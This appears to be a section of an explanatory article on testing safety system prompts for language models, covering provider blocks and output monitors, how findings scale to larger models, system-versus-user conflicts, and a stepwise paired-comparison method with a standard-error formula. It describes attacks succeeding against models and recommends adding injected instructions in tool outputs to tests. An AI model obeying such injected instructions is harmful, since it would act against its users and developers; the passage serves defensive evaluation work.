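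### Safeguards outside the prompt

OpenAI describes the model as one part of the system users interact with, alongside monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. The company also uses system prompts for purposes largely unrelated to safety. In January 2026, for example, it updated a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.

An outside safeguard can make a prompt look more effective than it is. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the provider blocked some requests, particularly high-risk requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model never answered them. The researchers counted these blocks separately from refusals. A test that combines the two could credit a safety prompt with blocks made by the provider. The output monitor in Guo and colleagues' study, another outside safeguard, stopped some attacks that had already succeeded against the model, so it could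 help even where the system prompt had failed.

### From small models to frontier models and agents

Researchers have tested only some of the small-model findings on stronger systems. Safety prompts had little average effect on several strong agents, while rules in system prompts and made-up earlier conversation turns clearly influence many recent models. Wang and colleagues compared role and task prompts, with and without examples, only on models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and neither McCauley and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison.

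These results may not carry over to deployed systems. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that gave conflicting rules about format and style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and in others it made no difference which message contained the instruction. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's influence grew with model size. Tests on small models may therefore underestimate how closely a larger one follows its system prompt, although the prompt has less to improve in a model with stronger safety training.

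When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in many of the experiments on refusal, usually followed the user. But its activations indicated which one it would follow, and shifting them in a suitable direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The researchers tested this on only four conflicts, none of them about safety.

### Testing a prompt on the actual model

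A developer can find out what a prompt does with a fairly simple comparison:

1. Keep the model version, settings, tools and outside filters the same throughout, and include a condition with no safety text. Without that baseline, a model that already resists the attacks will make every prompt look good.
2. Change one element at a time, such as the stated role, the instruction to refuse, the warning about tools or the examples. Test at least one paraphrase of each prompt.
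3. Send every version the same harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks from the application. For an agent, include tool outputs that contain unwanted instructions.
4. Record refusals, limited help, full help and blocks by a filter separately. OpenAI's Model Spec has favoured "safe completion" over flat refusal since September 2025, so a safer answer may not be a refusal.
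5. Check a sample of the labels by hand. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models often preferred answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On one group of conflicts, most of them did worse than random guessing.
6. Let testers adapt their attacks to each of the best versions, with the same time or number of attempts for each. Keep some requests out of sight while writing the prompts, and use them for the final comparison.

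Because every version receives the same requests, the developer can count the requests on which two versions differ. Suppose the new prompt fixes b unsafe answers and causes c new ones among n harmful requests. The improvement and its approximate standard error are

D = (b − c) / n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If a new prompt fixes ten answers and worsens four among 200 requests, the improvement is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 6.6. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the developer would need to test more requests before choosing the new prompt. The same calculation works for refusals of harmless requests. Repeated runs of the same request show how much the answers vary, but they do not count as separate requests.

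The developer should repeat the comparison when the model changes, because a prompt tuned for one model may protect less well, or cause more refusals, on the next. OpenAI, for example, updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol six weeks later.
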